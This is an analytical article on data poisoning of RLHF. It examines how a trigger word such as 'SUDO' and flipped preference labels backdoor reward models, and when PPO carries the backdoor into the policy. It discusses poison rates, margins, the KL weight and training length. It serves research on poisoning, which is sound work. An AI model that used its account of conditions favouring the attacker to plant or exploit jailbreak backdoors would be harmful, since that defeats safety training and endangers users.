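# Does PPO-based RLHF resist poisoned reward models, or do the experiments only make it look that way?

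## How poisoned preference data can reach a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI made the method famous in 2022 by using it to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of post-training, which is all the work developers do on a model after its initial training on web text.

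The comparisons often come from contractors or users whom the developer cannot vet individually, so an attacker could contribute some of them. Data poisoning means planting examples in a training set to change what the resulting model does. The poisoning discussed here creates a backdoor, which is a behavior the model shows only when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. For example, an attacker might want a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests from everyone except people who know the trigger.

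Planting a backdoor in the reward model, which predicts people's choices, is easier than getting it into the language model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) backdoored the reward model by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, but needed to poison about 5% to backdoor the language model. Whether that gap reflects real robustness depends on what happens when the language model is trained with the reward model.

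### The stages of training

The classic RLHF method comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models. The method starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of those responses. The resulting model answers questions instead of continuing the text.

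The next step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version of the process, in which a crowdworker types a message, sees two responses from a language model and picks one. For the harmlessness data, the workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counts as chosen. Rando and Tramèr ran their poisoning experiments on the core of that data, a set of about 42,000 comparisons called harmless-base.

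The pairs train a reward model. This is usually the SFT model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The reward margin is the score of $y_c$ minus the score of $y_r$, and $\sigma$ converts it into the predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. At a margin of 0, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. At a margin of −2, the reward model favors the rejected response and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the margin, so adding 10 to both scores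 doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The language model in training is now the policy. It receives a prompt and generates a response, the reward model scores the response, and PPO makes the tokens of better-scoring responses more likely and those of worse-scoring ones less likely, in small steps. Each response generated in this way is a rollout. The updated policy then produces fresh rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as

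$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses $y$ to the prompts $x$ that the developer supplies. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the SFT model, and it is zero when the two are the same. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the SFT model, while a small one lets it move further to increase its reward, including reward that the reward model assigns by mistake. Developers' choices of $\beta$ vary a good deal. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether. The InstructGPT paper also reports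 trying a third term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and Rando and Tramèr kept a term of this kind.

### One poisoned pair

Given a prompt that asks for help with a crime, an honest labeler prefers a response that refuses to one that helps. The attacker adds a trigger to the end of the prompt (Rando and Tramèr mostly used the word "SUDO") and labels the response that helps as the preferred one. The attacker leaves both responses exactly as the language model wrote them.

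A developer would have trouble spotting poisoned data. Harmlessness data is full of requests for help with crimes, because it is collected to provoke bad answers. Odd labels are common too. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by label quality. The trigger can also be inconspicuous. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer and "no games".

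In reward-model training, the flipped pair has more pull than its rarity suggests. Suppose the reward model has already picked up the ordinary judgment and scores the refusal 2 points higher. For a clean pair that is a margin of +2. For the poisoned pair, whose labels run the other way, it is −2. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin has size $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.12 for the clean pair and 0.88 for the poisoned one, so the poisoned pair pushes on the scores about seven times as hard. It can't push them toward a general liking for harmful answers, because thousands of clean pairs push back. Honest labeling errors push just as hard, but they have no word in common and tend to cancel out. The flipped pairs do have a word in common, and the reward model can fit both them and the clean pairs by making its judgment depend on that word. For a prompt $p$,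 Rando and Tramèr write the attacker's aim as a pair of inequalities:

$$r(p,\,y_{\text{harmful}}) < r(p,\,y_{\text{harmless}})$$
$$r(p+\text{trigger},\,y_{\text{harmful}}) > r(p+\text{trigger},\,y_{\text{harmless}})$$

Once PPO begins, training no longer uses the original pair. When a PPO prompt ends in "SUDO", the policy writes a new response, which may resemble neither of the two in the dataset, and the poisoned reward model scores it. The score is high if the response complies with the request and low if it refuses, so when the policy complies, the update makes similar responses more likely the next time the trigger appears. If every rollout for triggered prompts is a refusal, the reward model can only rank refusals against each other, and the update has no compliant text to reinforce.

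The attacker chooses prompts and labels but does not write the rollouts used in PPO. In an interface like Anthropic's, the attacker does not even write the two responses in the poisoned pair. Under PPO, the poison affects the policy only through the reward model's scores on text the policy generates. Poisoned SFT data works much more directly, because training raises the probability of the text in the dataset, even if the model would not have produced it on its own. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also trains on the responses in the dataset, without a separate reward model.

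The experiments do not always isolate this route. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned their starting models on the chosen responses from the poisoned dataset, so those models had already been trained on some harmful answers following the trigger before PPO began. They did this for simplicity and write that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean.

The attack also requires the trigger to appear among the PPO prompts, which depends on where the developer gets them. Bai and colleagues reused the 137,000 prompts from their preference data and added 369,000 written by a language model. The InstructGPT team used a separate set of 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the preference prompts, so the triggered prompts appear again during PPO without further effort from the attacker. If the developer draws PPO prompts from elsewhere, an attacker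 who can alter only the preference data cannot be sure that the trigger will appear.

### Two outcomes and a poison rate

An attack can therefore poison the reward model without poisoning the policy trained with it. When the trigger is present, a poisoned reward model prefers the harmful response, and a poisoned policy writes one. Transfer means that the backdoor carries over from the reward model to the policy. Evidence that the reward model is poisoned is not evidence of transfer.

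Researchers usually test a poisoned reward model by adding the trigger to every prompt in a held-out set of preference pairs and measuring accuracy, the share of pairs in which the harmless response still gets the higher score. Low accuracy means the attack succeeded, and accuracy well below chance (50%) means the trigger reverses the judgment more often than not. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reversal, though. A pair that flips by 0.1 points counts the same as one that flips by 5, but PPO maximizes the score itself, so the larger flip has a much stronger effect on it. Rando and Tramèr therefore also plot the reward margins.

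The natural measure for the policy is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the final model shows the attacker's behavior. Sanderson and colleagues measure it by reading the responses. Rando and Tramèr generated responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then scored them all with a clean reward model, after deleting the trigger from the prompts so that it could not affect the scores. A gap between the two sets of scores indicates a backdoor. This is less work than reading the responses, but it yields an average on an arbitrary scale, and the same average could come from a few very harmful responses or from many slightly worse ones. Results on one measure cannot be converted to the other. With either measure, researchers also need to test prompts without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves all the time has no backdoor in the sense meant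 here, and its developer would probably notice the misbehavior.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. It is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it is a share of. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, give their SFT poison rate as a share of the 4,500 refusal examples in an SFT set of 24,500, so their 2% is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the full set.

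For harmless-base the conversion is simple. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CLHA*, list its training portion at 42,537 pairs, which gives:

| Poison rate (share of harmless-base training pairs) | Approximate number of poisoned pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 212 |
| 1% | 425 |
| 3% | 1,276 |
| 5% | 2,127 |
| 10% | 4,253 |

Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% of the data, or two thousand pairs, may be impractical for a real attacker. But Bai and colleagues report that at one point roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data, or about 4% each on average. If the harmlessness comparisons were spread the same way, a single prolific worker who poisoned everything they submitted would have come close to 5%. So even if the 5% figure is right, a developer can rely on it only if no one person supplies that much of the data.

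The conclusion that PPO resists poisoned reward models may not hold in general, because several features of the experiments could produce weak transfer even if PPO isn't robust. A small reward model might learn a reversal that holds for pairs from the dataset but fades on the policy's own text. The policy changes only through scored rollouts, and a short run supplies few of them. If the trigger is also rare in those rollouts, nearly every update rewards refusing, and the policy may learn to refuse triggered prompts too. The runs may also have stopped while the policy's behavior on triggered prompts was still changing. This can happen even in a long run, so the number of steps doesn't show whether a run converged.

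A fifth factor is the base rate of the target response, meaning how often the policy gives the answer the attacker wants on triggered prompts before reinforcement learning starts. If that rate is close to zero, the poisoned reward model may have almost nothing to reward, even if the model is large, the run is long and the trigger appears often.

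## The gap between poisoned reward models and poisoned policies

The claim that PPO resists poisoned reward models goes back to a 2024 paper by Rando and Tramèr of ETH Zurich, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Some of the experimental design choices that saved them money may also have weakened the attack.

### The experiment

Collecting new human comparisons was too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker by adding "SUDO" and flipping the labels in a random subset of harmless-base. They then ran the whole training process on the 7-billion and 13-billion parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open-weight models.

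SFT used the chosen responses from harmless-base and its companion set, helpful-base, in which workers had picked the more helpful response. Rando and Tramèr trained the reward models on harmless-base alone and poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of the pairs. PPO reused the harmless-base prompts and ran for one epoch (one pass through the data). To save compute, every PPO run used a 7B reward model, even when the policy had 13B parameters.

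The final policies answered the 224 test prompts using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each policy gave exactly one answer per prompt. A clean 7B reward model scored the answers. Greedy decoding can make a gradual change look sudden. A policy that would comply with 30% of triggered requests under random sampling might still refuse all of them under greedy decoding, because a refusal is the most likely way for each answer to start. A little more training could then switch many answers from refusal to compliance at once.

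Rando and Tramèr also ran two checks without poisoning. PPO with a clean reward model produced much safer answers than SFT alone, so the training worked. Adding "SUDO" to the prompts of an unpoisoned policy made no difference, so the word isn't a jailbreak by itself.

### The reward model

The table gives the 7B reward model's exact accuracies on about 2,200 test pairs, taken from the paper's appendix because the main text rounds them. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how far the trigger moved the model toward completely reversing its judgment.

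| Poison rate (share of harmless-base training pairs) | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Progress toward full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | none |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 66% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 74% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 91% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 95% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 97% |

The clean reward model disagrees with the human labels on about 26% of pairs, partly because the labels are noisy. If the trigger flipped every judgment, the model would agree with the labels only on those pairs, so its accuracy would be about 26% rather than zero. An accuracy of 30.4% is therefore close to what full reversal would produce.

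About 212 poisoned pairs were enough to push accuracy on triggered pairs below chance. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed the same even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary pairs would see nothing wrong. Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, and got similar curves. The 13B reward models also behaved much like the 7B ones.

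Choosing the pairs carefully had mixed effects. Rando and Tramèr simulated an "oracle" attacker who poisons the pairs with the widest gap between the harmless and harmful responses, as judged by a clean reward model. This worked less well than random selection at 0.5% poison, with an accuracy of 49.1% on triggered pairs, but better at 3%, where accuracy fell to 29.0%.

### Between 4% and 5%

Unlike the reward model, the policy showed no clear effect from the trigger when 4% of the data was poisoned. At 5%, policies of both sizes developed a general backdoor that worked on prompts and topics outside the training data, and at 10% it was stronger. Scores on prompts without the trigger did not drop much at any of these rates.

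The paper plots the policies' scores without listing them, but it also prints answers to eight random test prompts, where the change is easy to see. With the trigger present, the 7B policy trained on 4% poison answered all eight with some version of "Please don't do this," while the one trained on 5% poison clearly refused only one. The 13B policy refused or dodged all eight at 4% and none at 5%.

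The reward model's accuracy can't explain this. Its accuracy on triggered pairs fell by 2.2 percentage points between 4% and 5% poison. With 2,200 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the drop is barely distinguishable from chance. The appendix gives one figure per poison rate, with no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary. For the 13B reward model, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 31.4% when the poison rate increased from 3% to 4%.

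The mismatch holds at other poison rates. At 1% poison, the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs had already dropped by 31 points, but the policy still refused. Between 5% and 10% poison, accuracy dropped by only 1 more point, while the policy's backdoor grew noticeably stronger.

So something else must change as the poison rate rises. Rando and Tramèr point to the reward model becoming more confident in its reversed judgments, and to more of the PPO prompts containing the trigger, because the developer reuses the poisoned prompts. Raising the rate from 4% to 5% adds about 425 triggered prompts, a 25% increase. Both factors increase together in the main runs, so those runs can't show which one matters. A two-epoch run at 3% poison produced a weak backdoor, but it doubled all of the training along with the number of triggered rollouts, so it doesn't settle the question either.

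### What accuracy leaves out

The missing factor may be the reward margin, which can keep growing after accuracy has stopped falling.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, work out why this matters. They study the reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the policy itself is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy, it equals half the average squared difference between their scores:

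$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

In a simplified version of the poisoning case, the policy complies with a triggered prompt with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses. Every compliant response scores $m$ points more than every refusal. The variance is then

$$p(1-p)\,m^2$$

Doubling the margin $m$ quadruples the variance. Accuracy depends only on whether $m$ is positive or negative, and it contains no information about $p$.

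Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. The variance here is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. If it falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles, and the real slowdown could be larger. The proof assumes exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model, and the supporting experiments used RLOO and GRPO, which are related to PPO. The result makes a margin-based explanation of the 4–5% jump plausible but can't confirm it for these runs.

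Rando and Tramèr plotted the margin for every test pair, with the margin without the trigger on the horizontal axis and the margin with the trigger on the vertical one. For a clean reward model, the points rise from left to right because the trigger changes nothing. As the poison rate goes up, the correlation becomes negative and keeps strengthening. With the trigger, the reward model comes to favor the harmful response even in the pairs where it most strongly favored the harmless one without the trigger.

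This fits the idea that the margin keeps growing after accuracy has stopped falling. But Rando and Tramèr normalized both axes before plotting, so the plots don't show how many points a refusal loses when the trigger is present, or whether that loss jumps between 4% and 5%. The raw margins would have been a useful addition to the appendix.

Even raw margins on the test pairs would be indirect evidence, because PPO depends on how the poisoned reward model ranks the LLaMA-2 policy's own answers. The published accuracies don't measure that either. Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark responses differ from what the policy writes. Anthropic's models wrote the responses in harmless-base, which are often several sentences long, whereas the LLaMA-2 policies mostly wrote curt refusals.

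### Two proposed explanations

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already tolerates noisy labels. Annotators often disagree, so a method that works on their data must tolerate many wrong labels.

There is good evidence that reward models tolerate random label noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that when labels were swapped on randomly chosen preference pairs, reward models did about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. But poisoned pairs share a trigger, unlike random errors, and Rando and Tramèr's reward models went wrong on triggered prompts with 0.5% of the data poisoned. If tolerance of label noise protected against this attack, the protection should have shown up first in the reward models, and it did not.

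A weaker version of the idea might still hold. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data made less certain predictions, which means smaller margins, possibly because the labels are noisier. The poisoned labels would be noisy too, because the attack swaps whatever label is already there. When the original worker chose the more harmful response by mistake, the swap rewards the safe response in the presence of the trigger, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Noisy data could therefore produce a reward model that reverses many of its preferences when the trigger is present, but only by small margins, giving PPO a weaker signal to learn from. In that case, the robustness would come from the dataset rather than from PPO. A developer with cleaner labels would get a more confident reward model and might find that a smaller amount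 of poison is enough to affect the policy.

Their other explanation is that the attacker can't write or label the rollouts used in PPO. This argument is stronger because it applies to any RLHF pipeline of this kind, not just one dataset.

The attacker's limited control over the rollouts doesn't explain the threshold, because that control is no greater at 5% poison than at 4%. How much protection this limit gives depends on how often the policy complies with triggered prompts on its own, which Rando and Tramèr don't report.

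A policy trained only to be harmless might learn to refuse everything, which would leave the poisoned reward model with nothing harmful to reward. To test this, they trained a reward model on both the harmlessness and the helpfulness data at 3% poison, then ran PPO on both sets of prompts. The backdoor still didn't generalize, which counts against blanket refusal as the whole explanation, although they tried only one poison rate.

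### Supervised fine-tuning on the same poison

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data using SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, where the PPO attack succeeds. Neither model acquired a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude that PPO makes the backdoor generalize.

Rando and Tramèr describe PPO as much more robust than SFT-based methods, citing an attack by Wan and colleagues that needed only about 100 poisoned examples. But that attack had a narrower aim, such as making a model write negatively about a chosen person or company. When the aim is a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any request, Rando and Tramèr's own results suggest the opposite, because the attack failed against SFT with 10% of the data poisoned but succeeded against PPO with 5%.

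A likely reason is that SFT and PPO-based RLHF use the poisoned pairs differently. SFT imitates the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. In harmless-base the two responses are often similar, so imitating the worse one on triggered prompts teaches the model little about what the trigger means. The reward model learns from the contrast between the responses. PPO then searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest on triggered prompts, and can end up with answers more harmful than those in the poisoned data. The same search makes answers to ordinary prompts safer, which widens the gap between triggered and ordinary answers.

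One weakness of the main experiment is that its policies had already gone through SFT on poisoned data before PPO started. SFT alone gave no general backdoor, so the one that appears at 5% can't simply be left over from that stage. But SFT could still have made the policy slightly more likely to comply when the trigger was present, which would give PPO something to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr claim that the attack works with clean SFT data but give no numbers, so the threshold in that case might be 5% or well above it.

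### How far the 5% figure applies

Rando and Tramèr acknowledge limits in their setup. They reuse the preference prompts for PPO and assume that the developer never checks the labels. Their preference data came from Anthropic's models, so they could not choose prompts that suited the model under attack, and they warn that the attack might go differently if the developer collected new comparisons during training. They also call RLHF "a brittle process," as some runs degenerated into useless text, and they adjusted the KL penalty and the number of training iterations to get usable models. Both settings affect how far a policy can move toward a poisoned reward, so a different choice could have shifted the threshold.

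*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find hidden triggers in five LLaMA-2 7B models. The same group used far more poison here, 25% of the data, to make sure that every model had a strong backdoor. On validation prompts, the five models' average scores from a clean reward model ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without the trigger and from −5.1 to −12.1 with it. Backdoors can clearly transfer to the policy at that poisoning rate, but their strength varied a lot between models trained with the same recipe and different trigger strings. A threshold measured with one trigger may therefore not be exact for another.

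A later experiment found transfer at a much lower rate. *GREAT* (2025), which is mainly about triggers made of angry or fearful language, follows Rando and Tramèr's training process and includes "SUDO" as a point of comparison. The researchers ran PPO on two small models and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the answers were harmful:

| Policy | Poison rate (share of training data) | Harmful answers with "SUDO" | Harmful answers without a trigger |
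|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 62.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 70.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 62.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 70.3% | 24.8% |

Here 1% poison was enough to produce a gap of about 40 percentage points. Raising it to 10% added only about 8 points to the attack success rate, with no sign of a threshold at 5%.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. *GREAT* poisoned only prompts about violence, so its attack was closer to Rando and Tramèr's single-topic version, which succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate. It also tuned its training settings on the "SUDO" attack itself, which may have favored the attacker. Its policies gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of prompts with no trigger, so PPO probably had many harmful responses to reinforce. Judging by the printed samples, Rando and Tramèr's policies produced very few.

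## What a fully trained policy would do with a poisoned reward

A policy may still refuse triggered prompts after PPO because training stopped before the poisoned reward had much effect, or because training converged on a policy that mostly refuses. Only refusal that survives further training is real robustness. The simple calculation below shows what each outcome depends on. Its margins and base rates are round numbers chosen for illustration, not experimental results.

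### The endpoint

Suppose again that the policy either complies with a triggered prompt or refuses. Let $q$ be the probability that it complies, $q_0$ the base rate, and $\Delta$ the margin by which the poisoned reward model scores compliance above refusal. For this prompt, the PPO objective reduces to

$$J(q) = q\Delta - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

plus a constant. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence from the SFT model. The odds of complying are $q/(1-q)$. Write $s$ for their natural logarithm and $s_0$ for its starting value. The slope of $J$ with respect to $q$ is then $\Delta-\beta(s-s_0)$, and the objective peaks where that slope is zero:

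$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

So full training multiplies the starting odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

The same rule holds for any number of possible responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

They credit the result to earlier work, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier. Only $\pi^*$ reaches the maximum, since *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that any other policy falls short by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

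The table applies the two-outcome formula to a base rate of 1% and to one of 0.01%.

| Margin Δ | KL weight β | Odds multiplied by | Final compliance from 1% | Final compliance from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 786 | 89% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |

Weak transfer can therefore persist in a fully converged run. With a margin of 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.3 and a base rate of 1%, the converged policy complies with about 5% of triggered prompts, and more training doesn't raise that rate.

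Noisy labels could produce a margin that small. If 62% of the labels on similar pairs favor one side, a well-fitted reward model gives that side a margin of 0.5. So if Rando and Tramèr's policies at 4% poison had converged, label noise in harmless-base might be why they still refused.

The KL weight matters just as much. At Bai and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.001 and a base rate of 1%, a margin of 0.005 points would be enough to make a fully trained policy comply 60% of the time. If a policy trained with such a weak penalty still refuses, it is probably because training is unfinished or the reward model doesn't reverse its ranking on the policy's own text, rather than because the margin is small. Values of $\beta$ from different papers are hard to compare, though, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

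Experiments with DPO, which aims at the same optimum without running PPO, give some support for the role of $\beta$. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2 7B with DPO after poisoning 4% or 5% of the harmless-base pairs, and the backdoor became stronger as they lowered $\beta$.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible theoretical result in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They prove an upper bound on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs to install a chosen policy through RLHF. Part of the bound grows with $\beta^2$ and roughly with the square of the KL divergence between the chosen policy and the starting one. The proof assumes linear reward models and an attacker who can design the responses freely, so the bound doesn't predict a poison rate for a real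 language model.

### The speed of learning

PPO approaches the endpoint in small steps. A small change in $s$ changes $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much, and in this simplified setting only triggered prompts contribute. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the training prompts, the expected gradient with respect to $s$ is

$$\varepsilon\; q(1-q)\;\big[\Delta-\beta(s-s_0)\big]$$

The bracketed term reaches zero at the endpoint, and the factors $\varepsilon$ and $q(1-q)$ shrink the gradient without moving that point. Halving the share of triggered prompts therefore doubles the training time but leaves the final policy the same. The rarity of triggers affects the result only because training stops before the policy reaches the endpoint.

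The base rate $q_0$ affects both the speed of learning and the endpoint. A low $q_0$ slows learning at the start because it makes $q(1-q)$ tiny, and it also lowers the starting odds that $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ multiplies. But if those odds are ten times lower, the attacker needs only an extra $2.3\beta$ of margin to reach the same endpoint, which is about 0.002 points at Bai and colleagues' setting. So when the penalty is weak, a low base rate also matters almost entirely because training is finite.

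The slow start can be severe. Without a KL penalty, the gradient formula has an exact solution for the time a policy takes to reach 50% compliance:

| Base rate | Time to reach 50% compliance (1% base rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.4 |
| 0.01% | 93 |

A policy that starts at 1% spends 88% of that time below 10%. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result in their work on reward variance. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response and a favorable reward model, training time grows at most in proportion to one divided by the rewarded response's initial probability.

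SFT doesn't have this problem. Training directly on a compliant response pushes $s$ up with strength $1-q$, which is close to 1 when compliance is rare. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on small classification tasks. When the starting model gave the rewarded answer almost no probability, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. Unlucky sampling can't explain the failure, because the tasks had so few possible answers that the researchers could compute each gradient exactly. They also prove that low reward variance weakens a prompt's gradient under PPO itself.

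Slow growth followed by fast growth can look like a threshold. Suppose 5% of the PPO prompts contain the trigger, compliance starts at 1%, there is no KL penalty, and the run ends just as compliance reaches 50%. If only 4% of the prompts contained the trigger, the same run would end with compliance at about 6%. Greedy decoding could widen the difference. Unfinished training might therefore account for much of the jump that Rando and Tramèr saw between 4% and 5%, although the run would have to stop at the right moment.

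Rando and Tramèr's two-epoch run at 3% poison covered more triggered prompts than the one-epoch run at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor, so trigger frequency can't be the whole explanation. In this calculation, the most likely reason is a smaller margin at 3%.

A developer might not notice that such a run was unfinished. In the example with a margin of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, going from 1% to 60% compliance raises the objective on triggered prompts by only 0.09 points. If those prompts are 5% of the total, the average over all prompts rises by 0.004 points, which is probably too little to see on a training curve.

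In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between speed and endpoint for GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. In their model, without a KL penalty, the policy ends up giving only right answers or only wrong ones, whichever the reward favors on average. The strength of that preference affects only how fast the policy gets there.

One experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python using a faulty checker that passed 60% of wrong programs and 50% of right ones. The model's success rate fell from about 13% to 0.2% in 1,410 steps, so a slight reversal of the reward was enough to eliminate nearly all correct programs. But the model already wrote wrong programs about 87% of the time before this training, which makes them a much easier target than a response it initially gives 1% of the time. The checker was also faulty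 on every prompt, whereas a backdoor reverses the reward only when the trigger is present.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious omission is probably that the policy uses the same parameters for clean and triggered prompts, so rewarding refusals on clean prompts can also teach it to refuse triggered ones. Suppose the margins and compliance rates are similar on both and 5% of prompts contain the trigger. If more than about 5% of the effect of each clean update carries over to triggered prompts, compliance on triggered prompts falls at first. The lower $q$ then slows any recovery. This hinders transfer and makes trigger frequency matter more than it does in the formula. A large policy may eventually learn to separate the two kinds of prompt, but one with too little capacity could settle on a compromise, which would also change the endpoint.

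Limited capacity also means that a lower $\beta$ may not always help the attacker. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal policy, a small $\beta$ pushes it toward a narrow set of high-scoring responses. This is a qualitative prediction for pass/fail rewards. In the poisoning case, the policy might collapse onto one stock refusal before it learned to respond to the trigger, leaving no compliant responses to reinforce. The near-identical refusals from Rando and Tramèr's 7B policy at 4% poison look a little like this collapse.

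PPO's clipping mostly slows learning. It removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set proportion before the next batch of rollouts. With a 20% limit, a response at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, so clipping slows rare responses the most. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has almost no effect on the average direction of training when the steps are small, so it shouldn't change the final policy much.

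Advantage normalization can matter far more, depending on how the developer does it. A response's advantage is how much better it scores than the policy's average or expected score on that prompt. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt, which in the two-outcome case is $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The margin cancels, so a reversal of 0.5 points pushes as hard as one of 2 points. For pass/fail rewards, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that repeated training leads to final odds equal to the starting odds times

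$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right)$$

where $q$ is the final success rate, ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is never more than one half, so the effect is the same as a margin of at least 2. Under this kind of normalization, a small margin would no longer protect the policy.

PPO implementations that normalize across a whole batch of prompts keep the differences in margin between prompts. In the standard method that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before running PPO. Normalizing the resulting advantages rescales both parts together, which changes the speed of training but not the ratio $\Delta/\beta$. Normalizing the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty changes the endpoint. This helps the attacker if the scores' original standard deviation was below one point and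 hurts the attacker if it was above one.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust the size of updates automatically, but they don't make up for weak gradients on particular prompts. In their work on vanishing gradients, Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the prompts with stronger gradients still dominate. Adam might make transfer more likely late in a run, once the policy does well on the clean prompts and their gradients have shrunk, because it would then enlarge whatever signal remained, including that from triggered prompts.

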